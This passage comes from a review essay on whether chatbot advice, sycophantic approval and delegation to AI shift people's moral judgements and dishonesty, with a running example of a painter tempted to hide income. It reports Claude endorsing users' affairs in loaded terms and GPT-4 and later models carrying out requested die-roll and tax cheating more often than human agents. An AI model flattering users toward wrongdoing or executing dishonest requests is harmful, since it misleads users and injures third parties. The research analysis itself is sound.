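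Cheng and colleagues do not appear to have answered Tappin, but they have answered a related criticism from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng argued in a letter to *Science* that online comments may be a poor stand-in for real social life, where people flatter one another too. Simanaitis (2026) quotes both the letter and the reply in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*.

The reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, argues that the right human comparison depends on the role people expect an AI to play, such as adviser, editor or neutral outsider. Cheng and colleagues chose people with no stake in the dispute because users often see AI as neutral, and they found similar results with paid online raters. They agree that any single comparison is imperfect and that nobody yet knows whether friends and relatives would approve more or less often. The reply reasonably defends how they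 measured approval, but the study still lacks a group that received no advice.

Two other experiments offer comparisons closer to the ones Tappin wants. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared AI advice, human advice and no advice. Participants thought the AI was considerably more sycophantic than the human advisers, but neither kind of advice changed what people did when their choices carried an incentive. Confidence in the decision averaged 82.7 with AI advice, 83.4 with human advice and 78.7 with none, differences small enough to be due to chance. There was fairly good evidence that AI and human advice had the same effect on confidence, but weaker evidence that AI advice had no effect, so a small increase remains possible.

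*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking to an AI made people more confident, but it also made their choices more alike and, where there was a correct answer, more accurate. This happened even though the model's language was measurably sycophantic. If the AI had simply strengthened whatever each person was inclined to do, their choices should have moved further apart. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the tendency for choices to become more alike but did not reverse it.

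The paper leaves open whether approval has a stronger effect on choices that involve a person's identity. Political choices may be one example, since *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Tax evasion may be another, because it affects whether the painter can think of herself as honest.

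### People who ask a chatbot for permission

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model first discarded plainly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest for three risks, on a four-step scale from none to severe. One risk was that users would hand over their moral judgments to the chatbot. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's, although that is a lenient test with only four steps. A model then grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, which protected users' privacy.

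Severe cases, in which someone systematically relied on Claude to tell right from wrong, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

When users did hand over moral judgments to Claude, they nearly always asked directly for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed the answer. In one group of conversations, about personal choices such as spending, drug use and dating, users asked whether what they were doing was okay and accepted Claude's view. They often adopted its moral language and the commitments it recommended as their own standards. This did not necessarily make them more lenient with themselves, because Claude described some of their habits as virtuous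 and others as unhealthy.

Another group, people having or considering affairs, comes closer to self-serving justification. They asked Claude whether they were justified. Claude described their spouses as "emotionally dead" and the affairs as "choosing authenticity", and told users what they deserved. Users accepted these descriptions and often based decisions about leaving or confronting their spouses on them.

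The study cannot show that Claude talked these people into it, because nobody randomly assigned some of them to a less approving chatbot. Someone who has already decided to leave a marriage may seek approval and keep talking to a chatbot that provides it, but might have left just as soon without that approval. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they usually could not find out what the person did next. They found no clear case of a user adopting a moral judgment that conflicted with the user's own values, but they could detect this only if the user expressed regret or something similar in the same conversation.

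The study's figures also cannot show how often people seek moral justification for wrongdoing, or how often they receive it along with instructions. The initial screening removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, on the grounds that a model should not empower such users. It might therefore have removed a conversation about deceiving the tax office.

The study does support one of Cheng and colleagues' findings. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of positive ratings than average. People seem to like this kind of conversation in ordinary use as well as in experiments.

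### When the chatbot criticizes the act and helps anyway

All this research concerns approval, but many paired responses criticize the act. Such criticism resembles the disapproving replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, which left people less sure of themselves than approving replies did. The accompanying instructions may have the opposite effect, because people often took even neutral replies as approval, so plain help could already suggest to the painter that her plan is acceptable. If so, adding a warning would make her less sure, while adding praise for her motives or a reason why the act is acceptable would make her surer.

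The experiments give only a rough idea of how large these effects might be. The shift of 0.6 standard deviations in the live conversations is the difference between disapproval and approval. If plain help has an effect halfway between the two, adding approval would make the painter surer by about 0.3 standard deviations, and adding disapproval would make her less sure by the same amount. If she already takes plain help as full approval, explicit approval would add nothing, and a warning could lower her confidence by as much as 0.6. Both estimates assume that disapproval affects her as much when help follows it as when it stands alone.

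That assumption may be wrong. The painter might reason that a chatbot that really objected would have refused to help, and so treat its remarks on honesty as a formality. Cheng and colleagues' participants could not draw this conclusion, because the disapproving replies did not also include help with the action in question.

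## Whether a chatbot's recommendations and reasons change moral judgements

A chatbot can judge what the painter has already done, as when it takes her side over last year's tax return, or advise her beforehand on what would be right, with or without giving reasons. In several experiments, such advice changed what people judged permissible, and a recommendation without reasons seemed to have most of the effect of one with reasons. However, the participants were judging imaginary cases and had nothing to gain from their answers.

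### Advice on the trolley problem

The early experiments used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In the switch version, a bystander can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

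In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed Americans one of these answers along with one version of the trolley problem, telling some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral adviser.

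Participants' judgments followed the advice in both versions, and knowing that it came from a chatbot made little difference. Eighty percent said they would have judged the same way without any advice, but only 67% thought the other participants would have. The judgments that participants said they would have made without advice also followed the advice they had received. If the painter is like these people, asking her whether a chatbot influenced her would reveal very little.

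The analysis covered only 767 of the 1,851 participants because, as planned, it excluded everyone who could not say afterward who had advised them and what the advice had been. People who remember advice have probably paid attention to it, so the results may overstate its effect on an average reader. A user who skips the ethical comments to get to the instructions is more like the excluded participants.

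Later studies support the main finding but suggest limits. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, reports two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced them about as much as an expert's, though not on every decision, and it had especially little effect on decisions based on negative emotions. People who worried more about making mistakes were easier to influence, while trust in AI made no difference. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones but still moved towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to moral rules rather than consequences.

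### Advice with and without reasons

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl next asked whether people follow a chatbot that has no moral authority because it produces plausible arguments. They tested this with 1,269 people in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, later published as *Justification optional*. Participants judged a trolley dilemma after reading advice for or against the sacrifice. The advice was attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser and came with or without a justification, making eight groups. People accepted advice no more readily when it included a justification, whichever source they believed it had.

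The researchers suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. Someone who cannot choose between two terrible outcomes may be glad to let anybody else decide. This explanation fits the painter less well, because she wants the money and would be looking for permission, rather than being torn between two duties. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it cannot show how far the advice moved people from the judgements they would have made on their own.

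Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In the last of their three studies, 663 people in Britain judged such a dilemma, asked a chatbot about other problems, then read the chatbot's advice on the original dilemma and judged it again. The advice always favored the selfish choice. Some participants read good reasons for it, and others read only the recommendation, with a neutral summary of the situation to keep the length the same. A third group read absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

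| Advice to make the selfish choice | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| With good reasons | about 10 points towards the selfish choice |
| With no reasons | 7 points towards the selfish choice |
| With absurd reasons | 7 points away from it |

The first figure is an estimate from the averages that Landes and colleagues report. The difference between good reasons and no reasons was not statistically significant, but judging by the published test statistics, its margin of error is about 4 points either way, so good reasons might have added nothing or as much as 7 points. The study is good evidence that a recommendation can change moral judgements without reasons, but weaker evidence that reasons add nothing.

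Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing is obviously wrong. Most participants, however, said the chatbot had not affected their answers. Participants given good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them think again, but their judgments had not changed significantly more.

Participants followed selfish advice even though they rated it poorly and found the chatbot less trustworthy when it gave such advice. In the first study, they rated the quality of selfish advice at 39 out of 100 on average, compared with 79 for altruistic advice. The second study, with 490 people, measured judgments before and after the advice. Selfish advice moved judgments about 18 points towards the selfish choice, while altruistic advice moved them only 6 to 11 points the other way. Part of this gap may be because people already leaned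 towards the altruistic choice and had less room to move in that direction.

The second study also varied the quality of the advice the chatbot gave before the dilemma. One version gave useful advice and the other gave nonsense, such as suggesting interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of a group project. Participants thought much less of the chatbot that gave nonsense, but its advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much. This counts against the idea that a chatbot needs to establish good moral character before it can influence anyone's judgment, and a single acceptable-looking reply may be enough.

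### Why thin ethics might be enough

If a bare recommendation persuades people nearly as well as a reasoned one, the quality of the ethical reasoning in a paired response may matter little. "On balance, this seems fair", followed by instructions, might reassure the painter almost as much as a careful discussion of how the tax system treats small traders. Only an obviously silly excuse would be likely to put her off. The experiment's absurd reasons involved aliens and fortune-telling squirrels, and a chatbot's ordinary excuses for tax evasion would sound much more sensible.

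The same finding is also a reason to doubt that ethical framing has much more effect than plain help. If the painter already takes plain help as approval, a few remarks in favor of the act would add little. The experiments cannot settle this because none of them tested practical help without a recommendation. Even the bare recommendations explicitly stated what the person should do.

A reason could also be useful to the painter even if it didn't change her judgment. She could give it to her husband or the tax office, or repeat it to herself when she signs the form. A single rating taken a minute after the advice would not capture this self-serving use.

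### Conversations with a chatbot that takes sides

A longer exchange might influence people more than a short piece of advice. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots from GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that morality consists in following rules, such as not killing. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most overall well-being. Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots, exchanging two or three messages on each, and judged each dilemma right after discussing it.

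The measure came from a method by Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski that estimates the two inclinations separately. Each dilemma describes a harmful act. In ten of them the act does more good than harm, so the two views conflict, and in the other ten it does not, so both views reject it. Someone's utilitarian score, U, is the share of acts they reject in the second set minus the share they reject in the first. Their deontological score, D, is the share they reject in the first set divided by (1 − U). For example, a person who rejects nine of the ten acts that do more harm than good, and five of the ten that do more good than harm, has

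U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83.

With this method, researchers can detect whether a chatbot raises one inclination without lowering the other. If they asked people only about the conflicting dilemmas, the two inclinations would look like opposites.

In the second of two experiments, 274 Americans either talked to one of the chatbots or judged the dilemmas alone. Compared with people who judged alone, those who talked to the deontological chatbot scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on deontology and 0.75 lower on utilitarianism. Those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 higher on utilitarianism, but their deontological scores did not differ significantly. These are large effects, and the group without a chatbot makes them easier to interpret than results from experiments in which everyone receives advice.

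The first experiment followed 124 people over three weeks. They judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. By then, the deontological group had kept about 70% of its initial shift, and the utilitarian group about 80%. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had internalized the principles. But all three rounds used the same 20 dilemmas, so participants may have remembered their earlier answers. New dilemmas in the final round would have better tested whether their principles had changed. Also, 34 of the 160 people recruited did not complete all three rounds, which could have skewed the results if those who disliked the conversations were more likely to leave.

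In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the change extended to participants' views on 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, a ban on private gun ownership and torture in interrogating terrorists. Participants rated how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they would be to vote for it. The deontological chatbot appeared to reduce support for nearly all the policies, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, by making people more deontological. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect on any policy.

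These indirect effects are estimates of how much of a chatbot's influence passed through the change in moral inclination. They rely on the assumption that nothing else explains why more deontological people disliked the policies. No one cast a vote or gave anything up, though Lyu and colleagues describe the ratings as evidence about real-world decision-making. The experiment shows that arguments about dilemmas can affect what people say about other moral questions, but it did not test whether they would act differently.

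### Five minutes of persuasion towards leniency

For harmful requests, the most directly relevant question is whether a chatbot can make wrongdoing seem less wrong. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested this with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Participants rated eight minor wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), including a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly and a teacher using a ruler to hit the hand of a student who fell asleep in class. After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again.

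For four of the acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating without saying so. If the rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, citing motives, pressure, missing information, or reversible consequences. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, citing harm, duties, or people the participant might have overlooked. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. After the other four acts, participants talked to a neutral chatbot about unrelated subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. In an online follow-up two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts again.

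| Ratings of how immoral the acts were | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The participants therefore became more lenient about acts they had condemned and stricter about acts they had tolerated. But regression to the mean would tend to produce both changes even without persuasion. A single rating reflects a person's settled view plus passing influences, such as mood or a hasty reading. Such influences will have raised many of the unusually high ratings, so the next ratings will tend to be lower. Unusually low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot always pushed people in the same direction as this regression, except when the first rating was exactly 5.

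A simple formula gives an idea of how much regression could explain. If *r* is the correlation between two ratings of the same act,

expected change towards the average = (1 − *r*) × distance of the first rating from the average.

The average first rating was about 6.1. In the leniency group, first ratings were about 1.4 points above that average and fell by 0.67 over two weeks. In the strictness group, they were 2.9 points below it and rose by 1.48. A correlation of about 0.5 between the first and second ratings would account for both changes entirely. That correlation is plausible for single ratings made two weeks apart, but the paper does not report the actual figure.

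The steady average after neutral conversations does not rule this out, because high ratings should fall and low ratings should rise, and these changes largely cancel out. The study's overall measure of persuasion has the same problem, because it counts any movement towards the middle as success after a persuasive conversation but lets rises and falls offset each other after a neutral one.

Teng and colleagues recognized the problem and ran a better check in their supplement. They compared the acts for which the chatbot had argued for leniency with only those neutral acts that participants had also initially rated above 5. Immediately after the conversation, ratings fell more for the leniency acts, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The corresponding result for strictness was clearer (p = 0.008). Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain all of the immediate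 change.

The two-week result is much less certain. Between the second and third ratings, the highly rated neutral acts fell significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered did not. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But it also means that the gap between the two sets narrowed without anyone trying to lower the neutral ratings. Testing whether the effect lasted requires comparing the change from the first rating to the last for each set of acts, and the paper does not report that change for the matched neutral acts.

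Even the immediate change may not be entirely due to the chatbot's arguments. The neutral conversations were not about the act, so participants who discussed cats and dogs had less opportunity to reconsider their rating. Participants might also soften a harsh judgment after explaining it for five minutes to a chatbot that took no side. A control chatbot that asked the same questions without steering participants would have separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of discussing the act.

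The chatbot's arguments for leniency also did not significantly change participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, at either point. Participants thought the manager's favoritism slightly less immoral but would have punished it about as severely. If people can change one judgment about an act without changing another, there is little reason to expect a small change in either to affect their own conduct.

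*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers on ethical decisions in the military, gives more reason to doubt that the effects last. Robots influenced moral judgments as effectively as human advisers, even after people had worked with them for a long time. But the changes were temporary, and people often moved back towards their original preferences when they heard different advice. The painter would probably hear different advice too, from her accountant or a radio program about tax penalties, in the months between a conversation and the filing deadline.

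### Reversing a judgment after a counterargument

Many users will already have a view when they consult a chatbot, and the chatbot may argue against it. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in Japan with 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. Participants judged both versions of the trolley problem, watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud, and judged again. Overall, 32% reversed their judgement in the switch version and 37% in the footbridge version.

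| Share who reversed their judgment | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Switch version | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge version | 32% | 41% |

Older people seemed more likely than younger people to reverse their judgment, although chance could explain the difference (p = 0.08). Their ratings moved significantly further in the switch version. In the footbridge version, older people who reversed their judgment scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not. They may have relied on the chatbot to do some of their thinking. But only 12% of the older group had used such a system before, compared with 84% of the younger group, so age is hard to separate from unfamiliarity with the technology.

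The experiment cannot show that ChatGPT persuades people better than a human would, because no participant heard a counterargument from a person, a limitation Tamura and colleagues acknowledge. The lack of a control group that answered twice without hearing a counterargument is at least as serious. The six-point scale had no middle option, so moving one step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as reversing a judgment. Some people would have done that without hearing any argument.

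The same problem affects the study's findings about who is easiest to persuade. People who found the dilemma difficult were more likely to change sides, and in the switch version, people who were less confident in their answer were too. Trust in AI made no detectable difference. These results fit Ikeda's and seem reasonable, but people who are unsure of an answer are also the most likely to change it when they are merely asked again.

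If uncertainty does make people easier to persuade, a chatbot should have more influence over a painter who is really unsure whether a cash gift from a customer counts as income than over one who knows she owes the tax. The second painter may still want an excuse, but the chatbot is unlikely to change her mind about what the law requires.

### From a dilemma to the painter's own plans

In the experiments, the chatbot argued consistently for one side within each reply. A paired response, however, may argue against the act it helps with. If people follow the moral content, a warning should make the painter stricter with herself, just as the deontological chatbot made people more deontological. If they follow what they take to be the recommendation, the instructions may influence them more than the warning.

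The finding on absurd reasons also suggests that the painter might stop trusting a chatbot as a moral guide if it calls tax evasion unfair and then explains how to do it. Landes and colleagues think people stop deferring to advice once it shows signs of incoherence, and this contradiction is fairly obvious. Her loss of trust would weaken any effect of the ethical remarks, whether they condemn her plan or excuse it. She could still trust the instructions, since a contradiction about ethics doesn't indicate that the bookkeeping is wrong.

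Participants in these studies also had nothing to gain from the dilemmas they judged, which involved the trolley, the laptop and the manager's relative. The painter is judging her own plan and would gain from hiding her income, so she has a motive to accept permission and dismiss a warning. The experiments may therefore understate how much remarks excusing the act would influence her and overstate how much remarks condemning it would.

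Her judgment and her behavior might also change independently. She could come to think that small traders deserve more leniency and still declare every job because she fears an audit. Or she could go on believing that evasion is wrong and do it anyway, as the moral credits account would predict if she felt she had earned an exception. Her rating of how wrong tax evasion is would not show what she does in either case. Finding out whether advice makes people less honest requires experiments in which they can profit from a lie.

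## Whether advice and delegation change how much people cheat

Researchers can measure dishonesty with a die. In the standard task, a participant rolls it in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether any one person who reports a six is lying, but honest reports from a large group will average close to 3.5, the mean of the numbers from one to six. A clearly higher average therefore shows that some people lied.

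Experiments with this task suggest that advice to lie makes people lie more, while advice to be honest has little effect. People also cheat far more when they can leave the details to a machine. However, a painter who follows a chatbot's instructions still has to write the false figure on the form herself.

### Advice to lie and advice to be honest

In the main experiment on AI advice, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023, *Corrupted by Algorithms?*) gave 1,817 people the die-roll task. Participants could earn from 50 pence for reporting a one to £3 for reporting a six, but only one in ten, chosen at random, received the money. Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or lying, while a comparison group received no advice. People wrote some of the texts, and the rest came from GPT-J, a 2021 language model, tiny by current standards, that the team had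 trained on the human-written texts. Some participants knew whether a person or a machine had written their advice, while others knew only that the two were equally likely.

These are the results for participants who didn't know the source:

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 21% |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 | 22% |
| Human advice to be honest | 3.92 | 19% |
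| AI advice to lie | 4.59 | 32% |
| Human advice to lie | 4.58 | 39% |

AI advice to lie raised the average report by 15%, and it worked just as well when participants knew that a machine had written it. The percentage understates the change in dishonesty, because even honest reports would average 3.5. The average exceeded that figure by 0.48 without advice and by 1.09, more than twice as much, with AI advice to lie. The increase is about 0.4 standard deviations, whereas a reasonable range for moral licensing seems to be zero to 0.15. If 30% of people in the painter's position would hide income anyway, an effect of 0.4 would raise that share to about 46%.

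Many of the lies were small. Suppose that every liar reported a six whatever the die showed, and let *s* be the share of participants who did this. Then

share of sixes = 1/6 + 5/6 × *s*.

After AI advice to lie, 32% of reports were sixes, which makes *s* about 0.19. That would raise the average only to 3.5 + 2.5 × 0.19 ≈ 3.97. The actual average was 4.59, so many participants must have told smaller lies, such as reporting a five after rolling a two. This fits the theory of self-concept maintenance, according to which people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest.

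*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) reported the same difference between the two kinds of advice in an earlier experiment with 1,572 people. The advice came from GPT-2, an even older model, and participants played in pairs that earned money only if both players reported the same number. Among those who reported first, AI advice to lie raised the average number reported from 4.22 to 4.99, while advice to be honest left it unchanged.

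Participants already knew how to lie about a die roll, so the advice gave them encouragement but no practical help. That makes these experiments the best available evidence on how permission affects someone who already knows how to do wrong. The painter is in a similar position once a chatbot has explained how to under-report her cash income. If she resembles the participants, a remark excusing the act could affect her more than a warning against it. But the texts in the experiments urged people to lie, while a chatbot might only mention that the tax rules are hard on small traders.

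Advice to be honest may have a useful effect that this experiment missed. People who received no advice lied so little that the average could fall by only 0.48 before everyone was honest, but could rise by about 2. The confidence interval for AI advice to be honest runs from 0.28 below the no-advice average to 0.31 above it. At the lower end, the advice would have removed more than half of the lying. A larger experiment, or one with a stronger temptation to lie, could detect such an effect.

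After reporting their numbers, participants rated from 0 to 100 how justifiable it was to report a higher number than they had rolled. Among people who knew the source of the advice, the average rating was 41 after advice to lie and 28 after advice to be honest. Those who found lying more justifiable also tended to report higher numbers. These results are consistent with people using the advice as a self-serving justification, but some participants may have been defending a lie they had just told.

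Commercial chatbots are rarely this blunt, and just agreeing with people may not have the same effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but these differences could be due to chance.

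The margin of error runs from a drop in donations of about £10 to a rise of about £1, so the chatbot may still have made people somewhat less generous. However, participants could keep the money without lying. When the chatbot suggested an amount to donate, it suggested about £37 on average, so this agreeable chatbot was quite different from one that advises people to be selfish.

### Whether moral reminders restrain people

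Self-concept maintenance also predicts that ethical language will make people more honest. Someone who has just thought about honesty should find it harder to cheat and still feel honest. If so, a paired response would be safer than plain help, because the painter would read the chatbot's warning before its instructions.

The best-known evidence for this prediction was the Ten Commandments experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely, in which recalling the commandments seemed to stop cheating altogether. Participants who had recalled them claimed to have solved an average of 2.77 puzzles, no more than the roughly 3.1 solved by people who had to hand in their worksheets and so could not exaggerate. A set of policy recommendations to President Obama cited the result.

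The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* did not reproduce the finding that recalling the Ten Commandments reduces how many problems people claim to have solved. Even at the favorable end of its confidence interval, the reduction would be only about 6% of the original effect. This gives little reason to expect a general statement about honesty to keep anyone from cheating.

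A warning about tax evasion itself might work better, but the die-roll experiments don't clearly support this. Their advice promoting honesty was specifically about reporting the die roll, which participants were about to do, and it had no detectable effect. The experiments did not test mentioning a penalty, which might deter the painter without changing her view of the ethics.

Moral language from a machine may also fail to make people feel that anyone is judging them. In *No one is watching*, Espartel, Rohden and Araújo found that customers reported stronger intentions to behave unethically towards an AI service agent than towards a human employee, and the difference was statistically linked to feeling less judged. Prompting customers to think about being evaluated did not restore the feeling of being judged when they dealt with the AI. Dealing with an AI rather than a human affected intentions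 less when people cared strongly about being moral or thought that someone was likely to detect the misconduct.

This suggests a limit on warnings, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured what people said they would do. Its participants were also considering dishonesty towards the company the AI served, whereas the painter would be deceiving the tax office. She may think the chatbot is unlikely to judge her and still worry about a human auditor.

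### A good cause as an excuse

A chatbot can also excuse an act by pointing out that it would benefit someone else. It might tell the painter that the money she keeps would help her pay her apprentice. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) tested whether people cheat more when a good cause benefits.

Each of 144 participants, mostly university students in Hungary, played 20 rounds with a partner. They believed the partner was a person at another university, but it was a computer program. In each round, the program reported a number, then the participant rolled a die in private and reported a number. Both players could earn money only if the two numbers matched, which should happen about 3.3 times if players are honest. For half the participants, a win also triggered a small donation to a charity of their choice, at no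 cost to them.

The program reported random numbers to some participants and suspiciously high ones to others, so the team could test whether a dishonest partner made people cheat more. The average numbers of matches below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Partner | No donation | Donation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Dishonest | 4.3 | 5.7 |

The evidence that the donation increased matches was clear when the partner was dishonest (p = 0.008) but not when the partner was honest (p = 0.107). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. Conventional two-sided tests would give roughly 0.016 and 0.21. The increase was about the same size with both partners, so these results don't show that a good cause tempts people only when their partner cheats. With 36 people in each group, the experiment was too small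 to measure either increase precisely.

An analysis of all the groups together found a stronger effect of the donation (p = 0.004), but it probably overstates the certainty because its statistical model assumes that people in the same group differ little in how often they cheat. In three of the four groups, one person matched the partner in every round, which alone adds nearly half a match to a group's average.

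Mokos and colleagues suggest that the donation eased people's guilt about cheating. That would make it a self-serving justification rather than moral licensing, because the good deed resulted from the cheating instead of coming before it. But the donation was real, and some participants may have cheated partly because they wanted the charity to have the money. A chatbot that only mentions a good cause donates nothing, so its remark might have a smaller effect.

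In one of the other die-roll experiments they describe, people cheated less when the money went to an anonymous participant than when they kept it themselves, so a benefit to someone else does not always encourage lying. In another, by Jacobsen and Piovesan, people lied more when the experimenters taxed their winnings. Resentment of the tax may have given them an excuse, as it could for the painter, but they may also have lied to make up for the lost money.

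Cheating also rose sharply in an experiment that let people chat anonymously online before reporting their numbers. The chat was optional and participants wrote the messages themselves, so people can evidently talk one another into cheating without an outside adviser. A chatbot that readily agrees could have the same effect, but these participants were talking to others who faced the same temptation.

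### Handing the act to a machine

In all these experiments, participants who cheated had to report a false number themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a machine can report the number for them. The first two of its 13 experiments used the die-roll task. The computer showed each participant the same ten rolls, so the researchers could tell exactly who was dishonest. Participants earned 35 cents if they reported every roll honestly and 60 cents if they reported ten sixes.

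Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows two, report five". They could choose which of three sets of examples the program should learn from, one honest and two dishonest to different degrees. Or they could set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

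| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules | about 75% |
| Chose examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal | about 15% |

In the second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were almost the same as in the first. People arranged lies more often when they could ask for them less explicitly. In Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI*, Agne Kajackaite, a behavioral economist who was not involved in the research, says that lying damages people's self-image, and that the damage may be smaller when they nudge someone else towards lying. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* compares setting a goal to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

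The 15% figure counts only participants who set the seven-position dial to full accuracy. The researchers classed the other 85% as at least partly dishonest, but not all of them would necessarily have been happy to lie. A participant who set the dial one notch towards profit may have thought of this as a compromise. Still, the main findings held when the team analyzed the reported numbers instead of these categories. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports that between a third and a half of the people who set a goal cheated fully.

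The rule-writers' behavior is harder to explain by the idea that people delegate to avoid asking for a lie. They had to spell out any false report, yet about a quarter were dishonest, compared with 5% of people who reported the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this gap. Having a machine carry out a lie seems to make lying somewhat easier, even for people who have to write the lie out in full.

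Later experiments used written instructions, which are closer to how people use chatbots. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions for the die-roll task asked for some dishonesty, about the same share as among the rule-writers. Scientific American quotes one participant in a tax experiment who wrote, "Taxes are theft. Report 0 income." Another, in the die-roll task, told the AI to do whatever it thought was right, then added that they wouldn't mind earning a bit more. In that message the user, not the AI, supplied the ethical language and used it to make a request for cheating less explicit.

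### Whether a machine or a person refuses

Köbis and colleagues also used written instructions to compare requests to a machine with requests to another person. In the die-roll task, participants did not request significantly more cheating from the machine than from a person. In the tax experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of the declared amount would go to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 83% of their income and a person to declare 85%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

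The AI agents complied with requests to cheat more often than the human agents did. The Max Planck Society reports that when participants asked for full cheating in the die-roll task, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%. In the tax experiment, the figures were 61% and 26%. The human agents often refused even though they would have earned a bonus for complying. If the painter asked a bookkeeper to hide her cash, the bookkeeper might well refuse and make her think again. These models would have refused less often, although they are now old and current ones may behave differently.

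The team also tried to make the models more honest by adding ethical statements to their instructions, such as "remember that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity". This worked well on GPT-4, but in the die-roll task the three newer models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, still usually cheated when asked. A flat prohibition on misreporting, placed at the end of the user's request, worked best.

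These statements were addressed to the models, and the experiment measured only whether the models then cheated, so it doesn't show how a painter would react to similar words in a chatbot's reply. Such a statement could affect her more or less than it affects a model. The result is separate evidence from the failure of moral reminders to make people more honest, although general moral language did little in both cases.

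### Who feels responsible

People may cheat more through a machine because they feel less responsible for the result. Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, tested this with a game in which participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. They could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code. Using ChatGPT was free but made the experiment take much longer. About 35% of participants used it anyway, and they gave away significantly less.

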